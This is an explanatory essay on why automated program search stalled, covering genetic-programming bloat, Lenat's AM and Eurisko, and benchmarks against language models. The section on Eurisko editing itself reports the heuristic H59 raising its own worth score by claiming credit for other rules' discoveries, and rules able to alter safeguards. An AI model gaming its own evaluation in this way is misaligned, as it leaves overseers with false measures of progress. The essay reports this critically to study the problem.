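Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved formulas for up to a million generations to match x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², a standard test problem. A single server evaluated up to 139 billion program operations a second. The polynomial equals (x³ − x)², which fits in a tree of only 15 nodes, but crossover produced programs with almost 400 million instructions. This is an extreme case of bloat, the growth of programs without a matching growth in fitness.

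Langdon (2024) reports that improvement slows in such runs. In small populations, the programs converge to the same behavior. Large trees also become increasingly robust to crossover, because a change deep inside them seldom reaches the output. In some of the long runs, every member of the population behaved identically for tens or hundreds of generations at a time.

By then the speed had passed a trillion operations a second, about three times the combined clock ticks per second of Koza's whole cluster. Some of that speed was possible only because the search was achieving so little. If the software can prove that a child will score the same as its parents, it can skip most of the work of evaluating the child, and this happens very often in a converged population of huge trees.

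Runs can keep improving despite the slowdown, however. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs written as lists of instructions instead of trees, and gave them a harder task, predicting a chaotic series of numbers. These runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of four million instructions, and typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. That is more encouraging than the polynomial runs, and suggests that their simple target may have been part of the problem. But hundreds of improvements over tens of thousands of generations would leave most generations with none, and long, successful programs were again robust to most changes.

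These experiments count against the idea that ordinary runs were simply too short. They are weaker evidence about computing power in general, because Langdon used most of his computing power to run more generations. Koza's filter runs, by contrast, had used a population of 640,000 circuits, and a large, varied population might not have converged so soon.

### Whether much larger budgets would have helped

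Defenders of Koza's view can also say that nobody has given classical genetic programming anything like the resources used for modern neural networks. Langdon himself, following the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, asks what the method could do with computing on Google's scale.

Deep learning now uses far more computation than genetic programming, but it did not always. Koza's 28.8-day run in 2002 used about 9 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. Cycles and arithmetic operations are different units, but the two budgets were broadly comparable, and genetic programming had its budget ten years earlier. The largest language models have since used more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten million times as many as either run. Even Langdon's fastest software, running at a trillion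 operations a second for a month, would perform fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸.

Hardware explains part of the difference. The many small processors on a graphics chip have to carry out the same instruction at the same moment. This suits neural networks, which repeat the same arithmetic over large blocks of numbers, better than it suits genetic programming, where a population contains thousands of different programs.

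Langdon got around this with an interpreter that cycles through the possible operations. When it reaches addition, every program whose next step is addition performs it while the rest wait. Then the interpreter moves on to subtraction. Most processors are idle most of the time, but the method is still fast because there are so many of them. He used it to evolve populations of more than five million programs, so the hardware made the work harder but did not prevent it.

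The expected return on a larger budget probably mattered more. Laboratories could justify bigger neural networks because the errors of smaller ones had fallen predictably as data and computing grew. The nearest equivalent for genetic programming may be Koza's table, where ten times the computing produced about twice as many results. A cleaner test would hold the budget fixed and vary the method, as researchers have since done with language-model searches.

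Suppose someone ran classical genetic programming with ten million times the computing power of Koza's longest run. If every tenfold increase still doubled the output, the run would produce about 130 times as many results. In an exhaustive search like Massalin's, where each extra instruction multiplies the work by five or six, the same increase would allow programs only nine or ten instructions longer. Genetic programming can do better than exhaustive search as long as partly correct programs get partial credit and small changes still affect the score. In Langdon's long runs, though, small changes affected the score less and less as the programs grew.

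## The view that representation was the limit: AM and Eurisko

Most changes to Langdon's largest programs had no effect. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had the opposite problem with pieces of code about a page long, which most changes ruined. Lenat built AM to discover concepts in mathematics, then Eurisko to do the same in other subjects, including the discovery of heuristics. Eurisko was the first sustained attempt at self-application, and it convinced him that the language a program uses to represent its concepts matters even more than the rules that guide its search.

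### How AM worked

*AM*, Lenat's doctoral thesis (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, its worth, examples and more general versions. Most slots started blank. AM's only operation was to pick a slot and try to fill it, which often produced a new concept with its own record and blank slots.

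About 250 heuristics guided the program. Some added tasks, such as "find examples of set equality", to an agenda, along with reasons for doing them. The program rated each task by its reasons and worked on the highest-rated one. Other heuristics carried out the tasks. One, used as an illustration in *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982), takes any function f with two inputs of the same kind and defines a new function g(x) = f(x, x). It turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Still other heuristics were for judging what was interesting. According to one, if ten times as many things failed a test as passed it, a weaker test might be more interesting.

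AM used these judgments in place of a fitness function. Koza's circuit simulator could show that a filter didn't work, but AM had only rules of thumb about which concepts tend to be worth pursuing and any patterns it found in its examples.

### From equal lists to prime numbers

AM's route to numbers began with a test for whether two lists are equal. Very few of the pairs it tried passed, so a heuristic called for a weaker test. Deleting one clause was enough, as this outline shows:

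```
equal(a, b)        both are empty, or
                   first(a) = first(b) and equal(rest(a), rest(b))

same-size(a, b)    both are empty, or
                   same-size(rest(a), rest(b))
```

The second test no longer compares the elements, so it accepts any two lists of the same length.

Ken Haase rebuilt much of AM's design at MIT in the 1980s. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) explains that a rule called CANONIZE then took the two tests and looked for a standard form, meaning a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size become equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this, so (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). Lists of Ts behave like whole numbers, with joining as addition, and Lenat named them "Numbers".

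AM went on to multiplication, then used a heuristic about inverses to get to divisors. Another heuristic was to study the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs, which here meant numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and those with exactly three are all perfect squares (4, 9, 25 and so on). AM then restricted addition to primes, looked at the sums, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

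Haase describes the discovery of primes differently. He says a rule detected that some factorizations of numbers were pairs, and AM then collected the numbers with such factorizations. The two versions might be compatible, but it's awkward that published accounts differ on the main step in the program's best-known result.

AM found no new mathematics on its own, although Lenat says it inspired a little. Its rules also worked outside arithmetic. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there.

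AM still eventually ran out of useful discoveries. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* that as AM built new concepts from old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and altering or combining these longer definitions seldom produced anything useful. His first explanation was a shortage of heuristics. AM had started with heuristics suited to sets, and when it moved on to divisibility it needed new ones that it couldn't produce. So he decided to have the program explore heuristics as well.

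### Why changes to heuristics produced nonsense

Lenat began applying heuristics to heuristics in 1976, and the results were terrible. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace both this failure and AM's earlier success to representation.

AM's definitions were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language that grew out of mathematical work on functions. AM worked by altering this code and then checking what the altered version described. The definition of "set of sets", for example, tested whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often yields another. Combining code blindly is also much more likely to produce a short definition than a long one.

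Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp. Each had an IF part specifying when to apply it and a THEN part specifying what to do, and many of these parts were over a page of code. Small changes to this code almost always produced rules that were useless or worse.

Lenat responded by breaking the long blocks into many small slots. For instance, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he moved the printing into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. Repeating this many times over six years cut the average piece of code in a slot from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also held a known kind of content, so a change could swap one entry for another of the same kind. Lenat reports that a high percentage of the altered heuristics were then useful.

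He doesn't give the percentage before or after, and the slots weren't the only change in those six years. W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, for example, had helped him condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50. The diagnosis is still persuasive, because it explains why one set of operations worked on mathematics and failed on heuristics. But people did much of the rewriting, so any improvement in the searcher was partly their work.

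Eurisko could also define slots itself. According to *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), AM repeatedly gathered examples, looked for patterns, tested guesses and defined new concepts. Eurisko was intended to do the same, but also to create new heuristics occasionally and, more rarely, to change its representation. When Eurisko worked on circuits, the slot for a device's parts became overloaded, and a heuristic replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Eurisko produced about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

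### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament for the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to about 100 ships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Battles needed little tactical skill, so fleet design largely decided the winner.

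Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave the program a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet at random, simulated a battle between two versions, and listed the differences between winner and loser. It drew general rules from these differences, such as preferring more armor, and used the rules to guide later changes. Simulating a battle took 2 to 30 minutes, and the fleet work used 1,300 hours of computing in all.

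The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and Eurisko's side with 81. After three more exchanges, the opponent had 1 ship left and Eurisko's side had 46. Lenat won the tournament, though he had never played the game or seen anyone play it.

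Some of the fleet's strength came from loopholes. When enemy fire hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Another discovery came by accident, when a small lifeboat from a losing fleet survived round after round of a simulation because nothing could hit it. The final fleet included one such ship to guarantee a stalemate if the battle went badly, along with a strange, slow vessel that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat.

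Lenat divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favor and said that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The split was a guess, but it reflects how they worked. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that systems like Eurisko depended heavily on this kind of judgment from their users. But the program came up with the unusual designs and the rules behind them. A human opponent came up with a similar but less extreme fleet, which took second place.

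The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the best designs illegal or useless. But most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still held. One of them recommended choosing nearly extreme values, and it quickly led to a nearly defenseless ship that played a key part in the new fleet. Lenat won again. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the organizers then told him they would cancel the tournament if he entered a third time.

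The second win is good evidence that Eurisko could reuse what it had learned. Koza's high-pass filter run, by comparison, had to start again from random circuits. But Eurisko reused what it had learned only within a single game, and Lenat doesn't report how much computing this saved in designing the second fleet.

### Results in other subjects

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts. In roughly 500 hours it considered another thousand, of which 200 were interesting, both by the program's own scores and to people who inspected them. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. One heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute a function's inverse before using that inverse even once. It came from number theory, where multiplying is quick but finding every factorization of a number is slow.

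According to Lenat, Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time in set theory looking for heuristics and slots. If the same share applied to the whole 500 hours, each valuable heuristic took about 11 hours. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested this was because mathematicians had explored the subject too thoroughly, or because he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

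For the gains to compound, those 11 heuristics would have had to help Eurisko find more heuristics at least as fast as before. Lenat thought, plausibly, that the program would have run better if it had started with the rule about inverses. The obvious test would have been to restart Eurisko with all 11 and count the heuristics it found in the next 500 hours, but he doesn't report doing this.

The closest thing to such a test was a simulation of evolving animals. Eurisko detected which changes tended to occur together in successful offspring and made them together afterwards. For example, if a mutation made an animal worse at fighting, a heuristic made the same mutation more likely to increase the animal's alertness to nearby predators. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. He gives no figures, but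 the difference he reports supports his belief that learned rules can improve a search.

Circuit design took about ten times as much computing as the fleets. At first, Eurisko combined materials and electric fields, and quickly reproduced known components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor advising on the project, decided that this description was too low-level, so the team switched to describing the paths along which current flows. Heuristics about symmetry soon led to a compact device that computed two logical functions at once. The episode supports the view that representation was the limit, but a human expert supplied the better representation.

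### When Eurisko edited itself

Lenat represented about half of Eurisko's own functions as concepts, so that its heuristics could examine and change them. In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests only whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko conjectured, correctly, that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL. It then went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, because two separate lists can have the same contents, but a few made the program faster.

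Eurisko's control code, which decided what to work on next, was harder to improve than its heuristics. Lenat had made that code editable so that Eurisko could modify it, but he writes that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Dividing heuristics into small slots had made them easier to change safely, but large programs have thousands of interdependent parts. In his experience, automatic changes to code worked only where he had already divided the code into slots.

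Eurisko also did not always measure its own improvements reliably. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, based partly on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. After watching it run, he found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

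The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard as well. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program off limits to them. Later searches have also exploited flaws in their scoring rules, but H59 could change the records that determined its score. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) treats Eurisko as an early attempt at a system that extends its own evaluator and calls such heuristics parasitic.

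H59 shows why a self-improving program can't rely on its own measure of progress alone. Eurisko's internal scores ranked H59 among its best discoveries, although H59 discovered nothing. Protecting the scoring code prevented this, but it also stopped Eurisko from improving that code.

Some of the strange rules were harmless. In one experiment, Eurisko created a heuristic that rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion. It was among the first to be deleted because it was machine-made too.

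Eurisko could also learn from bad changes. Once, it loosened a heuristic by replacing AND with OR in the conditions for using it. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never relevant, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived prohibited replacing AND with OR in the IF part of a heuristic. By Lenat's count, Eurisko had produced more than 300 heuristics about heuristics by 1982, while people had written 25 during its development. The number is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much those heuristics improved the search.

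### Doubts about what AM had shown

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence. Researchers were building large, impressive programs without always making clear what theory the programs embodied, so others had no stable basis for further work. Ritchie and Hanna wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were somewhat obscure.

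Part of the difficulty was that the thesis gave the heuristics in English, and the code didn't always match the English. Lenat accepted many of the detailed corrections. He conceded that the 243 rules in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very large blocks of code, and that some rules weren't stored where he had said they were. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described, and that the complexity lay in the rules.

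Lenat's thesis also called parts of the program hacks, which made it natural to suspect that he had written special code to steer AM toward known results. He replied that by hacks he had meant knowledge about a particular dialect of Lisp, none of it specific to mathematics. He agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general moral but wished they had chosen another program to dissect.

If readers can't tell from the published rules how much a step depended on unpublished code, they can't tell how much of the discovery was already in the program. This criticism doesn't show that AM's results were fake. Lenat and Brown partly concede it in a paper that the journal printed directly after the critique, where they explain AM's success differently than the thesis did.

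### Discoveries that can't be used again

Haase thought Lenat and Brown's explanation was correct but incomplete. In the earlier *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) argued that a suitable starting language isn't enough, because a discovery program keeps adding to its language. From AM's starting point, one small code change was enough to define multiplication and five were enough to define divisors, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase thought AM's real achievement was defining numbers and primes as concepts that later steps could use.

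He concluded that discovery is a cycle that stops if the program can't use its own results as inputs. One of AM's good rules looks for two classes that partly overlap and defines the overlap as a new class. The result is also a class, so the rule can apply to it again.

AM used its CANONIZE rule only once, to get from lists to numbers. In general terms, the rule took a relation that sorts things into groups, such as "has the same size as", and picked a standard member for each group. But its code recognized only a few such relations, the ones that arise from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. Once CANONIZE had turned lists into rows of identical Ts, which served as numbers, the new objects had no structure that it could recognize, so the rule was of no further use.

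A more general version could have continued, perhaps grouping numbers by their remainder on division by 5, so that 1, 6 and 11 belong together, and arriving at modular arithmetic. Haase's own program, Cyrano, had a rule designed with this in mind. The rule defined each group, such as all lists with five elements, as a separate concept and carried operations over to the groups, so that joining lists became adding their sizes.

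By 1986 Cyrano had gone from basic operations on sets to numbers and arithmetic on them. A year later, Haase was still expecting it to reach modular arithmetic and fractions. So Haase convincingly explained why CANONIZE worked only once, but Cyrano's results did not yet show that a closed cycle would keep producing interesting mathematics.

Closing the cycle also makes the search much larger. Suppose a program has 115 concepts and one way of combining two of them. The first round has 13,225 possible ordered pairs. If every pair became a new concept, the second round would have about 178 million. A program therefore needs heuristics to choose among them, and Haase expected any fixed set of heuristics to perform worse as the vocabulary grew. Eventually the program would have to revise its own methods, which had been so difficult for Eurisko.

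Measured by the feedback ratio, CANONIZE contributed nothing directly to its own next discovery. A closed cycle allows a higher ratio but doesn't guarantee that gains will compound.

### Rival explanations and the recovered code

More than ten years after AM, Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program* that researchers still didn't understand why it had worked. He counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors, none of which anyone had tested rigorously. Lenat credited the heuristics in his thesis and the representation in his paper with Brown. In 1987, he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that AM and Eurisko were ultimately limited by a lack of common-sense knowledge. By then Lenat had started Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts for computers to use.

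Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search of it would have succeeded. At Carnegie Mellon, Weimin Shen had applied a different set of operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and many other functions without altering the code that defined them.

Shen's experiment is evidence against the claim that the tie between Lisp and mathematics was essential. It also suggests that the heuristics did less than Lenat first thought, at least for elementary arithmetic. But in a broader sense it supports the view that representation was the limit, since the building blocks and the ways of combining them determine how much of a search space is worth finding. It doesn't test Eurisko, where people had to provide the building blocks for each new subject.

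For decades, researchers couldn't run the original AM and Eurisko. Lenat said he hadn't kept copies, and later programs were reconstructions, such as the first version of Cyrano and Pythagoras, a simple AM clone in a textbook by Steven Tanimoto. After Lenat died in 2023, his password-protected files in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory became public. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes finding both programs there that November by searching for file names from Lenat's thesis. Another programmer soon ran Eurisko on a modern version of its Lisp system with almost no changes. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running it this way.

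Eurisko was a real program, and enough of it survives to run, but this does not yet confirm the results Lenat reported. The instructions come without any new fleets or heuristics, though *Eurisko lives*, on a Traveller players' forum, mentions a promise to release the game's files later. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so the set may not match the program in the thesis. Eurisko's fleet work ran on a Xerox machine, where Lenat kept a continuously updated copy of the program's memory for years, and that copy has probably disappeared.

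Even an incomplete Eurisko could help settle whether the heuristics it found helped it find more, a question Lenat left open. Someone could run it until it produced new heuristics, restart it with and without them, and compare how many more each version found in the same number of hours. They would have to leave out Lenat's morning reviews, or at least give both versions the same amount of human help.

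## The view that random changes to programs rarely help

Lenat blamed Eurisko's useless edits on a poor fit between heuristics and Lisp, but researchers in genetic programming ran into similar trouble in many other languages. Mutation and crossover change code without regard to what it does. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) starts from the observation that changing one expression will probably break a program, and that changing several is even more likely to. On this view, searches stalled because useful changes are rare, and get rarer as programs grow.

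### How fast the number of programs grows

Take the formulas from the first example, built from four operations and two possible tips, x and 1. A tree with n operations has n + 1 tips, so the number of different trees is

C(n) × 4ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where C(n) is the number of shapes a tree with n branching points can have. With two operations there are two shapes, 16 ways to choose the operations and 8 ways to choose the tips, which makes 256 trees.

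| Operations | Shapes | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 42 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 16,796 | 36 trillion |
| 20 | 6.6 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 50 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁷² |

In long programs, each extra operation multiplies the number of possible programs by almost 32. A computer that tested a trillion programs a second would need about 480 million years to test all those with 20 operations. A realistic language also has far more than four kinds of operation.

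There are too many possible programs to try them all, but a guided search could still succeed. As the number of programs grows, so does the number of correct ones, since there are endless ways to write x + x. Koza's group could reach Campbell's filter because their search gave some credit to even a single capacitor. So the number of possible programs matters less than how often a small change improves one.

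### What crossover usually does

In that first example, crossing x + 1 with x² + 1 could produce 30 children, two for each pair of cutting points. Four are perfect, eight have the same error as the better parent, and 18 are worse. This case is unusually favorable because the programs are tiny and a single swap can produce the answer.

Most of the children are worse because the usefulness of a piece of code depends on the code around it. The constant 1 is essential at the end of x² + 1, but if crossover replaces one x in x × x with that 1, the result is 1 × x, which is just x instead of x².

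*An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments that tracked how crossover disrupted schemas in whole populations. A schema is a pattern with some parts fixed and others open, such as "something times x, plus 1". Crossover often broke up these patterns early in a run. One-point crossover, which cuts both parents at the same position, started out as disruptive as ordinary crossover but became much less so as the run went on. One likely reason is that the programs had become more alike, so the pieces they exchanged were too. In that case the children suffer less damage but also contain less that is new.

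### Why programs bloat

Bloat makes every later generation slower, because a larger program usually takes longer to score. McDermott and O'Reilly add that very large programs are hard to read and tend to do worse on new data. They list half a dozen theories of what causes bloat.

Several of these theories attribute growth to idle code, which has no effect on what the program does. If only 10 of a program's 100 nodes matter, a random cut will usually hit one of the other 90 and leave the program's behavior intact, so idle code could protect a good program's descendants from crossover. *Going back to our roots* identifies such code as the main source of growth. But in 2000 Sean Luke tested the idea by preventing one kind of idle code from spreading, and the trees grew even more. He concluded that idle code was a symptom of growth rather than its cause.

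Another theory, crossover bias, is that repeated swapping produces many very small trees, which score badly, so selection removes them and the average size rises. This may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Langdon reported in 1998 that programs also grew in searches that used mutation alone.

The theory called "fitness causes bloat" fits both results better. When improvements are hard to find, most surviving children only match their parents' scores. Many more long programs than short ones behave in a given way, so a search that wanders among equally good programs tends to drift toward long ones. A related theory is that cuts deep in a program's tree are the least likely to change its score, and that larger trees have more places to make such cuts.

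Both theories depend on selection as well as variation. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) found that the selection method can greatly affect program size. They fitted formulas to data, keeping the crossover and mutation rates fixed and changing only how the search chose parents. On their synthetic problems, tournaments based on total error produced programs up to four times as large as those from a method that considers each test case separately. When each generation used only a tenth of the training data, most of this excess growth disappeared.

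People can also control size directly by limiting the depth of trees or subtracting points for length. The "Tarpeian" method gives roughly one in three larger-than-average programs a terrible score without running them, which also saves time. McDermott and O'Reilly note that several researchers had in effect declared bloat solved by 2012, although these remedies hadn't become routine. Bloat was therefore a real problem, but probably not the main one holding the field back.

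### Changes that never reach the output

Some changes have no effect even in code that runs and matters. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often this happens. He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, using populations of 50,000 and letting ten runs continue for 1,000 generations. He took one program tree from each of the ten runs; the trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five still made errors.

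Langdon then went through all 487,186 nodes on all 20 test cases, replaced the value each node computed with a random whole number, and checked whether the program's final answer changed. The answer stayed the same in 99.7 percent of the 9.7 million trials. Adding 1 to the value, the smallest possible change, gave nearly the same result.

The underlying reason is that most operations lose information. If an addition returns 8, operations further up the tree receive the same value whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Multiplying by zero hides any change to the other input. The language also had a function that looked up the program's earlier answers and returned a default value if the requested position didn't exist, so changing one out-of-range position to another didn't change the result.

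At each level of the tree, between 18 and 28 percent of the remaining disturbances disappeared. The chance that a disturbance survives d levels is therefore between about e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5). That is 4 to 14 percent after 10 levels and 0.1 to 2 percent after 20. Langdon concludes that once code is nested more than five to seven levels deep, most individual changes have no visible effect on the score.

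He disturbed values while the programs ran and did not edit their code, so 99.7 percent isn't the share of mutations that do nothing. The finding probably applies to deep edits too, because their effects have to travel up the same path. Evolution can even block that path completely. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes large evolved trees containing subtrees that return the same value whatever their inputs, so no change below such a point can affect the result.

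Programs are both easy to break and hard to affect, largely because the effect of a change depends on its depth in the program tree. A change near the output is likely to alter the answer, usually for the worse, while a change far below it is likely to have no effect on the answer. Most nodes in a bushy tree are far from the output, so most random edits give selection no difference in output to act on.

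### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People sometimes cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 as proof that no general search method can work. It concerns a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every possible rule f for assigning scores to candidates. Let a₁ and a₂ be any two search algorithms that never test a candidate twice. Then for any number of tests m and any sequence of scores d,

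Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all the rules f, and P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly the scores d in its first m tests. If every rule is equally likely, no algorithm therefore has an advantage on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores it sees.

With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, for example, there are eight rules. Whichever two candidates an algorithm tests, it finds a 1 under six of the eight. The result of the first test doesn't help it choose the second, because each untested candidate scores 1 under half of the remaining rules and 0 under the other half.

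The theorem is correct, but real problems don't come evenly from all possible scoring rules. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of numbers, in which similar programs have unrelated scores. A rule that scores programs by their behavior has some pattern, because it must give the same score to programs that do the same thing. Suppose the three candidates are 2x, x + x and x². The first two always score the same, which leaves four possible rules. Testing 2x and then x + x finds a 1 under two of the four, while testing 2x and then x² finds one under three. Riccardo Poli and Mario Graff used constraints of this kind in 2009 to prove that some algorithms for program search are better than others on average.

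None of this shows that mutation and crossover are among the better search methods. They do well only if small changes to a program's text tend to cause small changes in its score, and that has to be tested.

### Twenty-nine exercises for beginners

Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, assembled such a test from 29 introductory programming course problems, such as finding the median of three numbers and translating words into pig Latin. A search receives examples of inputs and correct outputs, usually 100 to 200 of them. A program succeeds only if it gets every example right and passes a separate set of tests, usually a thousand or more.

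Experiments on the first benchmark suite used PushGP, which evolves programs in Push, a language designed for the purpose. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports how the results improved over six years and introduces a second suite with harder problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 100 runs succeeds.

| Suite | Results | Problems solved | Average successes per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
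| First, 29 problems | 2015 | 22 | 23 |
| First, 29 problems | Best by 2021 | 25 | 42 |
| Second, 25 problems | 2021 | 13 | 10 |

Some gains were large, such as the rise from 16 to 97 successful runs in 100 at averaging a list of numbers. Part of the drop on the second suite is deliberate, because Helmuth and Kelly left out any problem that PushGP solved more than 60 percent of the time.

Random variation plus selection can therefore write small programs from scratch, which contradicts a strong version of the pessimistic view. But the problems were exercises for students and hobbyists, and nearly thirty years after Koza's book the method still failed on most attempts.

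*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) compared these results with those of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant built on a language model. Copilot received an English description of each problem and could offer up to ten alternatives if its first suggestion failed. It solved 24 of the 29 problems in the first suite, while the two most successful families of genetic programming solved 25 each. On the second suite, Copilot solved 15 problems and genetic programming solved 17.

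This near tie overstates how well genetic programming did against Copilot. Its totals combine the successes of many systems from different papers, typically with 100 runs per problem. On the six problems in the second suite that it solved and Copilot didn't, it succeeded in fewer than 10 percent of runs. It could also take days, while Copilot took seconds.

Copilot had an advantage too, because it may have seen some of the problems in its training data. When Sobania and colleagues typed only "Given a number of cents", it filled in the rest of a similar coin problem and wrote code for it. But when they changed the details of another problem, Copilot followed the new instructions correctly, so it wasn't only repeating memorized code.

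*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports a more even contest on the second suite between PushGP and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. When both had only examples of inputs and outputs, PushGP solved 17 problems and GPT-4o solved 15. When GPT-4o also had an English description, it solved 18 and was usually far more reliable than PushGP. For instance, it solved the Camel Case problem every time, while PushGP solved it in one run out of 100. PushGP still solved five problems that GPT-4o did not, and together the two methods solved 23 of the 25.

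These comparisons are now out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so beginners' exercises now reveal little about their ability. The results are still a useful measure of what blind variation could do.

### Keeping specialists

Much of PushGP's progress came from a change in how it chooses parents, called lexicase selection. Suppose three programs make these errors on four test cases:

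| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

C wins a tournament based on total error, even though it solves none of the cases. Lexicase selection puts the cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first. If several remain, it compares them on the second case, and so on. A wins whenever case 1 or 2 comes first, B wins otherwise, and C never becomes a parent. The search therefore keeps A and B, each of which has solved half of the problem.

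Down-sampling, a further refinement, scores each generation on a random subset of the test cases and uses the saved time to run more generations. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary lexicase selection solved 13 problems in the second suite and the down-sampled version solved 17.

Geiger and colleagues question how much of this credit belongs to lexicase. In their experiments, tournaments with down-sampling did about as well as lexicase and ran considerably faster. Down-sampling often helped even without extra generations, when it used only a tenth of the evaluations. But they studied fitting formulas to data, where a nearly correct answer is still useful, and used a version of lexicase that also keeps programs that score close to the best. Their result may not hold for exercises in which a program either works or doesn't.

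The variation in PushGP also changed, and the version that Hernandez and colleagues used had no crossover. Its mutation operator inserted random instructions throughout a program and deleted others. Each run tested about 1.2 million programs, fewer than the number of simple formulas with exactly five operations. So selection could achieve a surprising amount with random edits, even without crossover, which Koza had made central to genetic programming.

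### Making changes less blind

Reusable subroutines can shrink the search space. Suppose a formula needs four copies of the same five-operation piece, joined by three more operations. Written out in full, the formula has 23 operations, and there are about 4 × 10³² formulas of that size. If the search can define the piece once and refer to it by name, there are only about 70 billion combinations of a five-operation piece and a three-operation formula that may use it.

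The saving depends on the problem having repeated parts and on the search finding useful code to make into a subroutine. A bad edit to a shared subroutine also damages every part of the program that uses it. This may partly explain Langdon's observation that several attempts to evolve modular programs were never widely adopted.

Other methods try to control the effects of a change. *Biological insights on grammar-structured mutations improve fitness and diversity* (2023) proposes mutating the parts of a program at different rates, so that changes with a small predicted effect are common and those with a large one are rare. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* scores each expression separately and accepts a change only if the new expression scores higher than the one it replaced. Langdon similarly recommends testing deep programs closer to where the changes occur.

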